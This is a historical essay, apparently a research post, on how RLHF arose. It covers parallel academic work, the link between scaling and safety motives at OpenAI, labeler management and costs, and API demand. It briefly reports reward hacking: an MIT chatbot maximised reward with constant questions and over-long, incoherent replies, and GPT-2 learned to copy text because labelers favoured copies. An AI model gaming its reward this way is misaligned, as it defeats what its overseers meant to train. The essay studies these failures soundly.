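Three of the Darmstadt paper's six authors already knew the work of Christiano and colleagues, although the paper looks like an independent discovery because it did not cite them. In June, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) had described the 2017 experiments in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* and pointed out that the method failed on some robot tasks even after 5,000 comparisons. They also drew on the older literature on preferences, to which other researchers at their university had contributed. They could have arrived at the same design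 without the 2017 paper, though it's impossible to be sure that they would have.

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych were working on a different kind of tool, in which a user compared pairs of summaries for ten rounds. The system learned a reward for that user and topic, then used reinforcement learning to search for the best summary. They had proposed an earlier version in *APRIL* (2018), which shares its name with Akrour's method. They considered training one model on many people's preferences but rejected the idea for summarization, because what matters depends on the reader and the topic. For example, a summary of Kennedy's assassination should mention Lee Harvey Oswald, but a summary of Kennedy's childhood need not.

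### Chatbots and the origin of the KL penalty

OpenAI took its KL penalty from outside. Ziegler and colleagues credited it to two papers led by Natasha Jaques. The first, from 2017, trained a model with rewards based on music theory. In the second, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used the penalty on chatbots at MIT. Their chatbot was trained to maximise, on average,

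r/c + log ρ − log π

where r, ρ and π are the reward and the two models' probabilities, as in OpenAI's formula, and c is a constant. Multiplying by c gives r − c log(π/ρ), which is OpenAI's formula with c in place of β.

Jaques and colleagues needed the penalty because they trained on a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges, so the chatbot could not try a new reply and see how people responded. Without the penalty, it earned reward by asking a question every turn and making every reply as long as possible, and its sentences stopped making sense. With the penalty, it stayed coherent and became more polite and cheerful. OpenAI used the penalty for a similar reason.

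The MIT researchers disagreed with OpenAI about what kind of feedback to use. They cited the 2017 paper as an example of asking people to press buttons, and argued that this "does not scale". They preferred to infer what people liked from how they chatted, including their mood, the length of the chat and how often they typed "ha". Their chat page had buttons for voting replies up or down, but people seldom pressed them. A chatbot trained on the votes scored a total of 13.0 across five seven-point ratings, while one trained on the mood of people's messages scored 15.4.

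That result shows the weakness of relying on users to volunteer votes, but it offers little evidence about labelers who are paid to compare outputs. The implicit signals were also flawed, since the trained chatbots drew more positive reactions from people than the starting model did but did not get better quality ratings.

Two large companies also tried to improve chatbots with human feedback in 2019, and neither used reinforcement learning. Yi, Goel and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, used data from the Alexa Prize in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (2019). In this competition, Amazon's customers talked to university teams' chatbots. For more than 15,000 of these conversations, annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it was interesting. The researchers then trained a network,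 much like a reward model, to predict the answers.

They used its scores in two ways. First, the chatbot proposed 15 replies, and a ranking model used the scores to choose among them. Second, they added the scores to the chatbot's ordinary training. The scoring network took the chatbot's probabilities for every possible word as input, instead of the words it chose, so training could adjust the chatbot directly, without reinforcement learning. Together, the two methods raised people's engagement ratings from 1.80 to 2.31 out of 5, and most of the gain came from ranking.

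In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook and Stanford had their chatbot ask users for better replies instead of scores. They wanted to avoid numerical ratings because it is unnatural to ask an unpaid person for them in a conversation. When the chatbot estimated that a user was dissatisfied, it apologised and asked what it should have said. The researchers collected about 60,000 answers and trained the chatbot to predict them, which improved its choice of replies. The chatbot picked from about 128,000 replies that people had written, rather than writing its own.

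| Project | Institution | Feedback | Reward model | Reinforcement learning | Model | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Heidelberg | Ratings and comparisons of 800 translations | Yes | Yes | Recurrent translation network | Better translation from cheap feedback |
| Jaques and colleagues | MIT | Reactions in chats | No, hand-written formulas | Yes | Recurrent chatbot | Learning from recorded conversations |
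| Yi and colleagues | Amazon and others | Yes-or-no answers on about 160,000 turns | Yes | No | Recurrent chatbot with 512 units | More coherent and engaging replies |
| Gao and colleagues | Darmstadt | Ten comparisons per user and topic | Yes, for each user and topic | Yes | Neural sentence selector | Summaries suited to each user |
| Hancock and colleagues | Stanford, Facebook | Suggested replies | Only a predictor of satisfaction | No | Transformers with one or two layers | Chatbots that improve after release |
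| Böhm and colleagues | Darmstadt, Bar-Ilan | Ratings of 2,500 summaries | Yes, built on BERT | Yes | Neural sentence selectors | Summaries that people prefer |
| Ziegler and colleagues | OpenAI | 5,000 to 60,000 comparisons per task | Yes | Yes | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Tasks defined by human judgement, and safety |

### Why the other projects stayed small

None of the six outside projects trained a large, general language model. This limited what they could achieve, because better feedback for a translation network only improves its translations. GPT-2 could attempt many tasks, so Ziegler and colleagues could use the same procedure for continuing stories and for summarizing. They said they differed from Böhm and colleagues in wanting to explore human feedback more generally and with more computing power.

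Money explains some of the gap. Böhm and colleagues reused ratings that other researchers had collected, and left BERT unchanged partly because training it on long articles would have taken too much computing power. Kreutzer and colleagues used 30 student raters. OpenAI could pay for far more judgements than either group had. But Amazon and Facebook were far richer than OpenAI, and Amazon had already paid for a large set of judgements.

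Discouraging results probably put some people off. Before the TED experiment, Kreutzer and others had tried to improve translations of product titles with 148,000 star ratings from an online shop's users, but it didn't work, and they blamed unreliable ratings. As late as November 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) warned that noise in real users' feedback could prevent learning completely, and said there was surprisingly little research on the problem. The paper also said that nobody had evaluated how reliable the preferences in OpenAI's work were. That was too harsh, since Ziegler and colleagues had reported that when choosing among four outputs, their labelers agreed with them 38% of the time for happy continuations and 46% for Reddit summaries. Agreement that low might have led a team looking for a quick improvement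 to a product to give up.

The outside researchers also had less reason to continue. They wanted better translations, summaries or chatbots, and human feedback was one of several ways to get them. Böhm and colleagues suggested trying their method on translation, simplification and dialogue, but by the time their paper appeared, Gao had left Darmstadt for Royal Holloway, University of London. Such moves are normal in universities and make it hard to keep a project going for five years. OpenAI's group lost people too, but it had a permanent team and a plan that had to start with human feedback.

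The universities had the method but not the models, and ambition alone would not have got Heidelberg or Darmstadt those models in 2019. Companies such as Amazon and Facebook already had the money and the human judgements, so a few determined researchers there might have added the method. After September 2019 they would not have had to invent anything, because OpenAI released its code, a smaller trained model and some of the human comparisons.

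### Which laboratories built the whole pipeline?

Anthropic and DeepMind both trained large language models with RLHF before ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence that they discovered the method independently. Amodei and Brown left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper before DeepMind hired Irving.

Google's main AI research groups are a better test. They had large models and plenty of money, and Google's translation researchers had used reinforcement learning on text since 2016, with an automatic score as the reward. In January 2022 Thoppilan and colleagues published *LaMDA*, which described a chatbot with up to 137 billion parameters, not far below GPT-3's 175 billion. Crowdworkers judged whether its replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and Google trained LaMDA to predict these judgements.

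Google then used the predictions much as Amazon had. LaMDA wrote several candidate replies, discarded those with a low predicted safety score and ranked the rest by predicted quality. The researchers also used the predictions to select good conversations from the training data and trained LaMDA to imitate those conversations, but did not use reinforcement learning.

LaMDA therefore had a large language model, paid human judgements and a close equivalent of a reward model, and lacked only the last step of RLHF, the reinforcement learning itself. Ranking replies was a reasonable choice because it is simpler than reinforcement learning and less likely to go wrong. Its main drawback is that the system has to write several replies for every one it sends, which matters more for a product with millions of users than for a research project. Google might well have added reinforcement learning once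 it had to run LaMDA at that scale.

Even so, the researchers who built LaMDA could have read about RLHF in OpenAI's papers from 2019 and 2020, and they still chose something else. Google's FLAN and the T0 project, both from 2021, also trained models to follow instructions without a reward model. If a rich laboratory did not adopt a published method for two years, it seems unlikely that it would have invented it sooner by itself.

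No laboratory without ties to Christiano's group appears to have published a full RLHF pipeline for a large, general language model before ChatGPT, though one may have built such a pipeline without publishing it. The public record suggests that without the group, developers of the chatbots of 2022 would still have used human ratings, but more likely to rank replies or choose training examples than for reinforcement learning.

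## Did larger models bring RLHF about, or did RLHF's supporters push for larger models?

The university researchers who came closest to RLHF lacked the large language models that OpenAI had, so the models may have mattered more than anyone's motives. On this view, once OpenAI had committed to large language models, someone there would have needed a way to direct them and would have arrived at RLHF or something similar, whatever they thought about AI risk.

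### The case for scaling

Alec Radford started OpenAI's work on generative pretraining, which means training a model on a large amount of text before adapting it to particular tasks. He, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Ilya Sutskever described the first GPT model in June 2018. None of the four had co-written the 2017 paper on human feedback, and GPT was not an alignment project.

OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons to make the models bigger. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), describes Sutskever in its list of contributions as "an early advocate for scaling large generative likelihood models", meaning models that learn to give real text a high probability. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao writes that Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and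 Sam Altman wanted to attempt something as ambitious as possible. A planned investment from Microsoft was also at stake. In April 2019, OpenAI researchers showed an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the last holdout at Microsoft over the deal.

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the belief in size a formula. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the loss followed

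L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, so the formula predicts a loss about 30% lower. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data.

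The formula let OpenAI estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it. GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days to train, compared with tens for GPT-2 (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). But a lower loss only means better prediction, and Kaplan and colleagues said researchers still had to check whether it led to better performance on useful tasks.

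Human feedback also worked better with larger models. Christiano's LSTM prototype failed in 2017, GPT-2 mostly copied when summarizing, and the larger models of 2020 summarized well. In a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalled discussing an extreme version of this trend at the time, in which future models might predict people's judgements so well that nobody would need to collect new ones.

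This evidence makes it likely that RLHF for language wasn't feasible until larger models were available, whoever worked on it. It doesn't show who at OpenAI wanted those models, or why.

### What Anthropic's founders remember

In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation Anthropic recorded among its founders, Amodei and several others who had left OpenAI with him talked about their work there on GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3. Amodei said that RLHF on top of language models "was the whole reason for scaling these models up", because "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

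Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, added that "the scaling work was done as part of the safety team" that Amodei had started at OpenAI. He said the team thought "forecasting AI trends was important" for getting people to take safety seriously, and another founder agreed.

Amodei and Olah gave different reasons. Olah's reason, forecasting, explains the research on scaling laws better than it explains GPT-3. Forecasting requires many models of different sizes, and Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without training anything larger than GPT-2. Nobody had to build a 175-billion-parameter model to predict that it would do better, although building one was a good test of the prediction. Amodei's reason applies to the large models themselves, since RLHF can improve a weak model only to a limited extent.

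The founders were speaking at least three years after GPT-3, since one of them recalled visiting the White House in 2023. They also had a reason to describe scaling as a safety project from the start. Anthropic trains large models and presents itself as putting safety first, and that history makes its strategy look more consistent. Amodei made this connection himself when he said that the founders still believed in combining scaling and safety.

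"The whole reason" is also too strong. Moments earlier, one founder had recalled that making models bigger "kept on eerily working" on one project after another, which is a reason to continue regardless of one's views on safety. Another, apparently Jared Kaplan, then said that they were "also excited about safety". He added that another reason to work on language models was that they would have to pick up some of people's implicit knowledge. He said there was a worry at the time that powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate with people.

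Amodei had described the group's thinking differently to Fortune (2023). He said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group at OpenAI strongly believed both that models would keep getting better with more computing power and that they needed something in addition to scaling. In that account, the belief in scaling does not depend on RLHF.

However, what he told Hao in 2019, before GPT-3, supports his account in *Building Anthropic*: "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with." He wanted the model to be strong enough for a meaningful conversation about people's values. So he had already linked scaling to RLHF before ChatGPT made both famous, though he may have exaggerated the link.

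His remark that the models weren't smart enough also needs some qualifying. Ziegler and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-2 was capable enough for RLHF to work on simple tasks, but not for the conversations about human values that Amodei had in mind.

### Hao's account of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Hao's reporting is a useful check on what the founders say because she has little reason to flatter them. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she was one of the few journalists to gain access to OpenAI. She told the magazine that she sees companies like OpenAI as empires, and called the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could rival human intelligence, "a faith-based idea".

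She nevertheless writes in the chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025) that scaling laws, code generation and RLHF all "had begun as AI safety projects". She adds that many of the people at OpenAI who worried most about AI risk came to feel that Altman had co-opted their work.

Elsewhere in the book, Hao writes that the first GPT model attracted little attention, but OpenAI gave Radford more computing power to continue. Amodei, who was overseeing the work on human feedback, wanted to move it out of simulated environments and found the first GPT too limited, so he and Radford began working together. Radford collected a larger and more varied dataset, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained progressively larger models, ending with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

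Her explanation of GPT-3 is different. After GPT-2, Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to AGI. He argued that OpenAI should scale them up as fast as possible but delay their release to increase its lead over others. He wanted to train a single model on all 10,000 processors of a new supercomputer from Microsoft, when researchers considered a few dozen a large number. Many colleagues doubted this would work, and some preferred to scale more gradually. Amodei insisted, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed him.

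Wanting a lead was arguably still a safety motive, since a lead might give OpenAI time to make its models safe before a less careful competitor released something similar. But Amodei gave a different motive in *Building Anthropic*. A laboratory that wanted a lead would train the largest model it could even if it had no interest in RLHF.

Hao and the founders agree that safety researchers did much of the scaling. Their accounts are not fully independent, because Hao interviewed Amodei and may have relied on other members of the same group. The papers from the time are a separate check on both accounts.

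### Who worked on both?

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 paper, had six authors, three of whom also wrote the RLHF paper that appeared seven months later. The table compares the author lists of OpenAI's main papers on larger language models with that of the RLHF paper.

| Paper | Date | Number of authors | Authors shared with Ziegler and colleagues |
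|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT | June 2018 | 4 | Radford |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 6 | Radford, Wu, Amodei |
| Scaling laws | January 2020 | 10 | Radford, Wu, Amodei, Brown |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 31 | Radford, Wu, Amodei, Brown, Ziegler |

The overlap is larger than the table shows. Eleven people wrote the RLHF papers of 2019 and 2020. Five of them also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and its acknowledgements name all the others except Stiennon. Brown and colleagues thanked Irving and Christiano for early discussions of language model scaling, Ouyang for advice on human evaluations, Lowe for comments on drafts and Voss for help with running evaluations.

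Some of these people had leading roles. Amodei "designed and led the research" on GPT-3 and gave guidance throughout the scaling-laws project. Ziegler, Wu and Brown were among the seven people who built GPT-3's large-scale models and training infrastructure.

The papers give less support to Olah's statement that the scaling work belonged to the safety team. Radford co-wrote all four, and there is no sign that he or engineers such as Scott Gray, who wrote fast code for GPT-3's processors, were motivated by safety. Kaplan and colleagues did not mention safety in their introduction or discussion, but they thanked Christiano, Olah and Ajeya Cotra, who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy, forecasting when advanced AI would arrive. Her involvement fits Olah's memory that forecasting was one purpose of the work.

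### Three causal orders

Scaling may have led to RLHF, safety aims may have led to both, or the two may have developed separately and later been combined.

OpenAI started working on human feedback before its language models had become large and hard to direct, so scaling did not lead to RLHF. The 2017 paper appeared a year before the first GPT, and Christiano tried the method on language in the same year. Irving started his team in 2018, while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2. Neither he nor Christiano came to RLHF through Radford's project, where the work should have started if scaling had led to it. Scaling better explains why the method began to work on language in 2019 and 2020 than why anyone was trying it.

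If safety aims led to both RLHF and larger models, safety-motivated researchers should have started both projects, and they should have wanted large language models before their colleagues did. This prediction fails for the first GPT, which came from Radford and Sutskever, but fits much better from GPT-2 onwards, when Amodei was leading work on both. It also fits Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model RLHF team. Hao reports that shortly after Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019, he circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI that argued for scaling up language models.

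If RLHF and larger models developed separately and then came together, they should have had different staff at first and shared staff later. The 2017 RLHF paper and the first GPT paper have no authors in common, while the GPT-2 paper and the 2019 RLHF paper share three. The early work was not completely separate, since Radford helped Christiano with the LSTM prototype in mid-2017, but separate development followed by collaboration still fits the early dates best.

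The most likely history combines the last two. Scaling and RLHF had separate origins and came together in about 2018, because Christiano, Irving and Amodei all wanted a language model that could learn from human feedback, and Radford was building the best candidate at OpenAI. Amodei and his colleagues then pushed both.

### Why scaling is not a separate explanation

It is doubtful that OpenAI would have built larger models without the people who worked on RLHF, which weakens the argument that such models would have made RLHF happen anyway.

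If Amodei's group had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 but ignored human feedback, OpenAI would still have had the same models in 2020 and the same need to direct them, so someone else might well have developed RLHF or a substitute. If the group had never worked at OpenAI, the company would have lacked the leader of GPT-3 and several of the people who built it, so the need for RLHF might also have arisen later.

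Someone would still have built larger models. Brown and colleagues listed earlier models of the same broad type from Nvidia (8 billion parameters), Google (11 billion) and Microsoft (17 billion). The largest appeared a year after GPT-2 and was about eleven times its size. Another year at that pace would have produced a model as large as GPT-3 by early 2021, less than a year after GPT-3 itself. This rough estimate may be too early, because the three companies could have been responding to GPT-2, and Hao concluded that no other company spent without reservation on scaling until after ChatGPT. But Sutskever and Altman would still have wanted larger models at OpenAI.

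Christiano also thought the group's work on language models might matter more than its work on RLHF. In his 2023 comments, he wrote that the big argument for a negative impact came from "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models, not the RLHF stuff".

### Could the group have waited?

In the same comments, Christiano conceded a point that favours the scaling explanation. He found one argument against his work's impact most compelling: most follow-up work to RLHF did not work very well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only after it, so the group could have waited for others to do RLHF anyway and spent the time on approaches that work better with smaller models. He blamed his own misjudgement of how large models would have to be for debate and similar methods to work.

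The concession applies only to the follow-up work. RLHF itself worked for summaries in 2020 and for following instructions soon afterwards. But the concession weakens the main reason for starting early, because the methods meant to follow RLHF had to wait for larger models however early RLHF was ready.

The concession also assumes that larger models would have appeared while the group waited. Christiano and Amodei had both found the models too weak for what they wanted to do. Christiano decided in hindsight that he could have waited for better ones, but Amodei had gone ahead and built them. If the whole group had waited, GPT-3 would probably have come later too.

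## Could OpenAI simply buy the human judgements it needed?

OpenAI could buy human judgements, but it was unhappy with the labels it got in 2019, when it relied most heavily on an outside company, and it then took much of the work back in-house. It needed people to judge its models' outputs however large the models became, and by 2019 anyone with enough money could hire them through companies like Scale AI. If that had been all it took, the researchers who arranged the human half of RLHF would deserve little credit for it.

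### Clips and arrow keys, 2017

For the Atari games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues dealt with contractors themselves. A contractor signed up for a slot in a spreadsheet, opened a web page and pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better of two clips. The up arrow meant a tie and the down arrow meant "can't tell". If the page ran out of clips for more than a couple of minutes, the contractor messaged "@tom" on Slack, presumably Tom Brown.

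Contractors received a sentence or two of instructions for each task, plus some general advice. They had to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging clips of it, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. Even these short instructions affected the results. The researchers asked contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot called Ant stood upright, and Ant then learned better from human feedback than from synthetic feedback, apparently because of that request.

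Contractors also worked at uneven rates, so their comparisons could cluster in one part of training. One contractor did not follow the usual schedule, which made the Hopper robot's progress irregular. These were minor problems, because each judgement took a few seconds and the researchers could measure the result against the game's own score.

### Scale AI, 2019

Text takes longer to judge and has no score to check against. For the GPT-2 project, Ziegler and colleagues bought their labels through Scale's API. Their software sent Scale a prompt with four outputs, and Scale sent back the number of the best one. They explained each task with brief instructions and about 50 to 100 examples they had labeled themselves.

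Scale ran the quality checks. It taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected questions that several of them answered the same way. It then mixed these benchmark questions into the work of a larger group of freelancers and removed anyone who did badly on them. Scale had to change its usual system considerably because the tasks were subjective and OpenAI wanted answers very quickly.

The labels contained useful information but were much less consistent than the researchers' own. Labelers chose among four outputs, so random answers would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but they agreed with Scale's labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment (which continuation was happiest) and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. The paper's appendix gives slightly different numbers. There, 38% on sentiment and 46% on summaries are the agreement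 between pairs of labelers, while researchers and labelers agreed 44% of the time on sentiment and 38% on summaries. In both versions, the labelers' agreement with the researchers is far below the researchers' agreement with one another.

Some of the disagreement came from the task itself. Two careful people could disagree about whether an accurate summary that left out the main point was better than a complete one in bad English. This also made careless labelers hard to spot, because an odd choice might reflect careful judgement.

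### How the labelers taught the model to copy

Labelers had instructions to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but no instructions to reject copied sentences. A copied sentence is nearly always accurate, and a labeler can recognise one at a glance, whereas checking a paraphrase means reading the whole post. So labelers who wanted to work fast could choose the summary with copied sentences.

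GPT-2 already copied sometimes, so the early comparisons included copied summaries, which labelers tended to prefer. The reward model learned to score copying highly, and PPO made GPT-2 copy more often. The researchers were collecting new comparisons during training, so labelers then saw even more copied text. Nothing in this process would have corrected the mistake, because Scale's labelers also did the final evaluation and again preferred the copies.

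Ziegler and colleagues suspected this shortcut because accuracy alone could not explain why labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Later evidence suggests the labelers were partly right to prefer copied text for news articles. In 2020, a different, better-trained group of labelers still rated the first three sentences of a news article above the human-written summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 out of 7. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of these cases and found a gap of at least three points in 20. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information not in the article.

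The fault is clearer on Reddit posts. Scale's labelers preferred a post's first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, but summaries copied from a post's opening did poorly with the labelers used in 2020.

Changing the starting model was another possible remedy, besides better labels. When the 2019 team used the same labeling service but started from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries, the share of copied sentences fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news. But these summaries were much less accurate, and Scale's labelers still preferred the summaries from the model that copied more.

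### Why live collection made quality hard to control

The team collected comparisons while the model was training because a reward model fitted only to early outputs may misjudge later ones. Their software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers, paused training if too few answers had come back, and refitted the reward model 19 times in a run.

This left little time to check anything. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, that person's answers might already have gone into the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished, sometimes long after. The benchmark questions also became less useful as training went on. They used outputs from the original model, so at first a freelancer could not tell them from real questions, but the two began to look different as the model in training changed.

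The distance between researchers and labelers also caused trouble. After the bug that made a model write sexually explicit text overnight, the researchers suggested letting any labeler stop a training run, as Toyota workers can stop a production line.

They concluded that data quality was the main limit on their results and proposed collecting comparisons in batches. A team would gather a batch, fit the reward model, train the language model with the reward model fixed, and only then gather more. Each batch could take days without holding anything up, leaving time to check it.

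### Direct management, 2020

The next team, Stiennon and colleagues, switched to collecting labels in batches and also changed how it worked with labelers. It recruited them through Upwork, Scale and another labeling company, Lionbridge, but trained and supervised them itself on a website it had built. Before writing the instructions, the researchers compared many summaries, hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed where they disagreed.

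New labelers went through paid training, where some questions gave immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid labelers by the hour rather than per comparison, which gave them less reason to take shortcuts. They also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, sometimes discussed disagreements by video call, and dismissed the weakest labelers.

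Labelers had to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post, which discouraged them from judging summaries by how much they copied from it. This also exposed ambiguities that readers who already know the post tend to miss. Labelers then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

On the comparisons that the researchers had checked most, labelers agreed with them 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These were choices between two summaries, so random answers would agree 50% of the time, and the percentages can't be set directly beside those from 2019. A common correction is

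κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Who agreed with whom | Observed | Chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with one another, 2019 | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Researchers with labelers, 2019 | 38% to 46% | 25% | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Researchers with one another, 2020 | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
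| Researchers with labelers, 2020 | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |

By this rough measure, the researchers found the task about as hard in both years, while the labelers rose from well below the researchers' level to about the same level. The improvement is large, though the comparison makes 2020 look slightly too good. That team left out cases where someone had no preference, and the average over the whole training set was 73% rather than 77%.

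Some of the extra care may have been unnecessary. Excluding the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate, and comparisons that labelers were unsure about were still worth including. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought one judgement per comparison to get more comparisons.

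### About 40 contractors, 2022

InstructGPT had to handle almost any request, including offensive or dangerous ones, so Ouyang and colleagues more thoroughly screened the roughly 40 contractors they hired through Upwork and Scale. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. They also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text, because the researchers could not legally hire by demographic group.

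The researchers revised the labelers' instructions as the project went on. They had labelers put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what they said they really cared about. No labeling company could have made this choice for OpenAI, because it determined what the model would learn to do.

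The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same sources without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group. So the consistency of the labels probably did not come from the screening. But the screening may still have helped with sensitive requests, which was its purpose, and the second group produced no training data.

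Ouyang and colleagues did not state a wage. In an anonymous survey of 19 labelers, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and the other two were neutral. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of those who answered, and Americans 17%.

### What the labels cost

Only the 2017 paper gave a price for its labels, about $36 for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage. The table's costs for the later projects are estimates based on $20 an hour, nearly three times that wage. They assume one minute for each choice in 2019 and ten minutes for each ranking or written answer in 2022. The 2020 estimate uses the team's own figure of thousands of hours.

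| Project | Judgements | Hours of labeling | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and robots, 2017 | About 43,000 comparisons of clips | About 43 | About $850 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 120,000 four-way choices in the two main summarization runs | About 2,000 | About $40,000 |
| Summaries, 2020 | About 65,000 comparisons | 2,000 to 10,000 | $40,000 to $200,000 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 51,000 rankings and 14,000 example answers | About 11,000 | About $220,000 |

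These figures leave out the labeling companies' fees, most of the evaluations, the smaller runs and the researchers' own time. The 2019 figures also leave out the benchmark questions and the discarded answers, which in a short run could easily outnumber the labels the team used. The true totals could be several times higher, but a company that could afford to train a model like GPT-3 could still have afforded the labels. Money was a real obstacle for university groups like Heidelberg's.

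### A condition for RLHF, and partly its product

OpenAI could buy labelers' time, a way to find them and, from Scale, software for sending them questions. Its researchers still had to work out what to ask, when to collect the answers, and how to tell good labelers from those who were merely fast. They also had to work out whether the labelers' preferences matched their own, which took the most effort.

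None of this required a concern about AI risk. A product team would have noticed that its summarizer mostly copied, and could have thought of batches and a chat room. But Christiano's team had longer-term plans, which gave it more reason than most to try again after a disappointing result. It probably spared others only a short delay. The 2019 paper described the failures and proposed batches, and a year later the team published its procedure and part of its instructions. Anyone who started after September 2020 could therefore copy the remedy.

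Selling preference labels has since become an industry. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert puts a smaller contract in 2026 at about $500,000 and describes weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Suppliers are short of workers and favour famous or wealthy customers. Buyers usually throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones, and an inexperienced team may finish the contract with no clear improvement in its model. Lambert thinks few organizations have the time and expertise to make full use of such data, and many new teams use AI feedback instead. The market he describes is under far more pressure than the one OpenAI faced in 2019, but his account suggests that paying for labels still doesn't give a team the skill to use them well.

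RLHF on language models depended on the labeling market, because a handful of researchers could not have made tens of thousands of comparisons themselves. But the market did not cause RLHF. OpenAI began the work in 2017 with a spreadsheet and a few contractors, and other rich companies had the same access to labelers without developing the method. RLHF also helped shape the market. Scale had to rework its quality checks for OpenAI's subjective questions, and the detailed instructions that OpenAI later released for InstructGPT became, according to Lambert, a popular example for buyers of preference data.

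## Did API customers bring RLHF into the product?

On 11 June 2020, three years after its first paper on human feedback, OpenAI opened its API to an initial group of outside developers. The API was its first commercial product. If the demand for a model that followed instructions came from API customers, commercial incentives might explain the rise of RLHF better than the researchers' motives do.

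OpenAI's API began as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). VentureBeat reported that some companies, including Reddit, Quizlet and Replika, had tried it before the launch. By late September, OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications. It picked users from a waitlist until November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) opened the API to developers in all supported countries and counted tens of thousands already using its platform.

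In the API's launch post (OpenAI, 2020), Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder said the API would help pay for research and show what goes wrong when people use AI systems in the real world. They added that it had already pushed the company to work on making its technology usable.

### What customers found hard about GPT-3

GPT-3 only continued text, so a developer had to write something whose natural continuation was the desired answer. Long Ouyang described how this worked in an interview, Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*. To get a summary, a developer might paste in a few articles, each followed by its summary, then add the new article and "tldr". Once OpenAI began charging by the amount of text, those examples also made every request more expensive.

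The results were still unreliable. Andresen (2022), in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, reports that Ouyang said in a talk that making the original models dependable enough for commercial use took "a surprising amount of work", and that some developers might never succeed. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, adds that GPT-3 made up facts, could be racist or sexist, and tended to drift into descriptions of violence.

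Developers adapted to these habits. Ouyang and colleagues noted that people seldom sent plain instructions to the regular GPT-3 models, presumably because these worked badly. OpenAI could therefore learn from the API's traffic what customers were trying to do, but the traffic contained few examples of the simple requests that a better model could have handled.

### Who proposed the instruct models?

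Christiano's account in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* begins with the summarization work. He wrote that his team polished it until it seemed "production-ready", and that some members then started applying it in production. Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the 2020 summarization paper, later led this effort, which grew into a separate team. The rest of the group, which Leike took over in 2021, moved on to tasks where people need an AI system's help with parts of the work.

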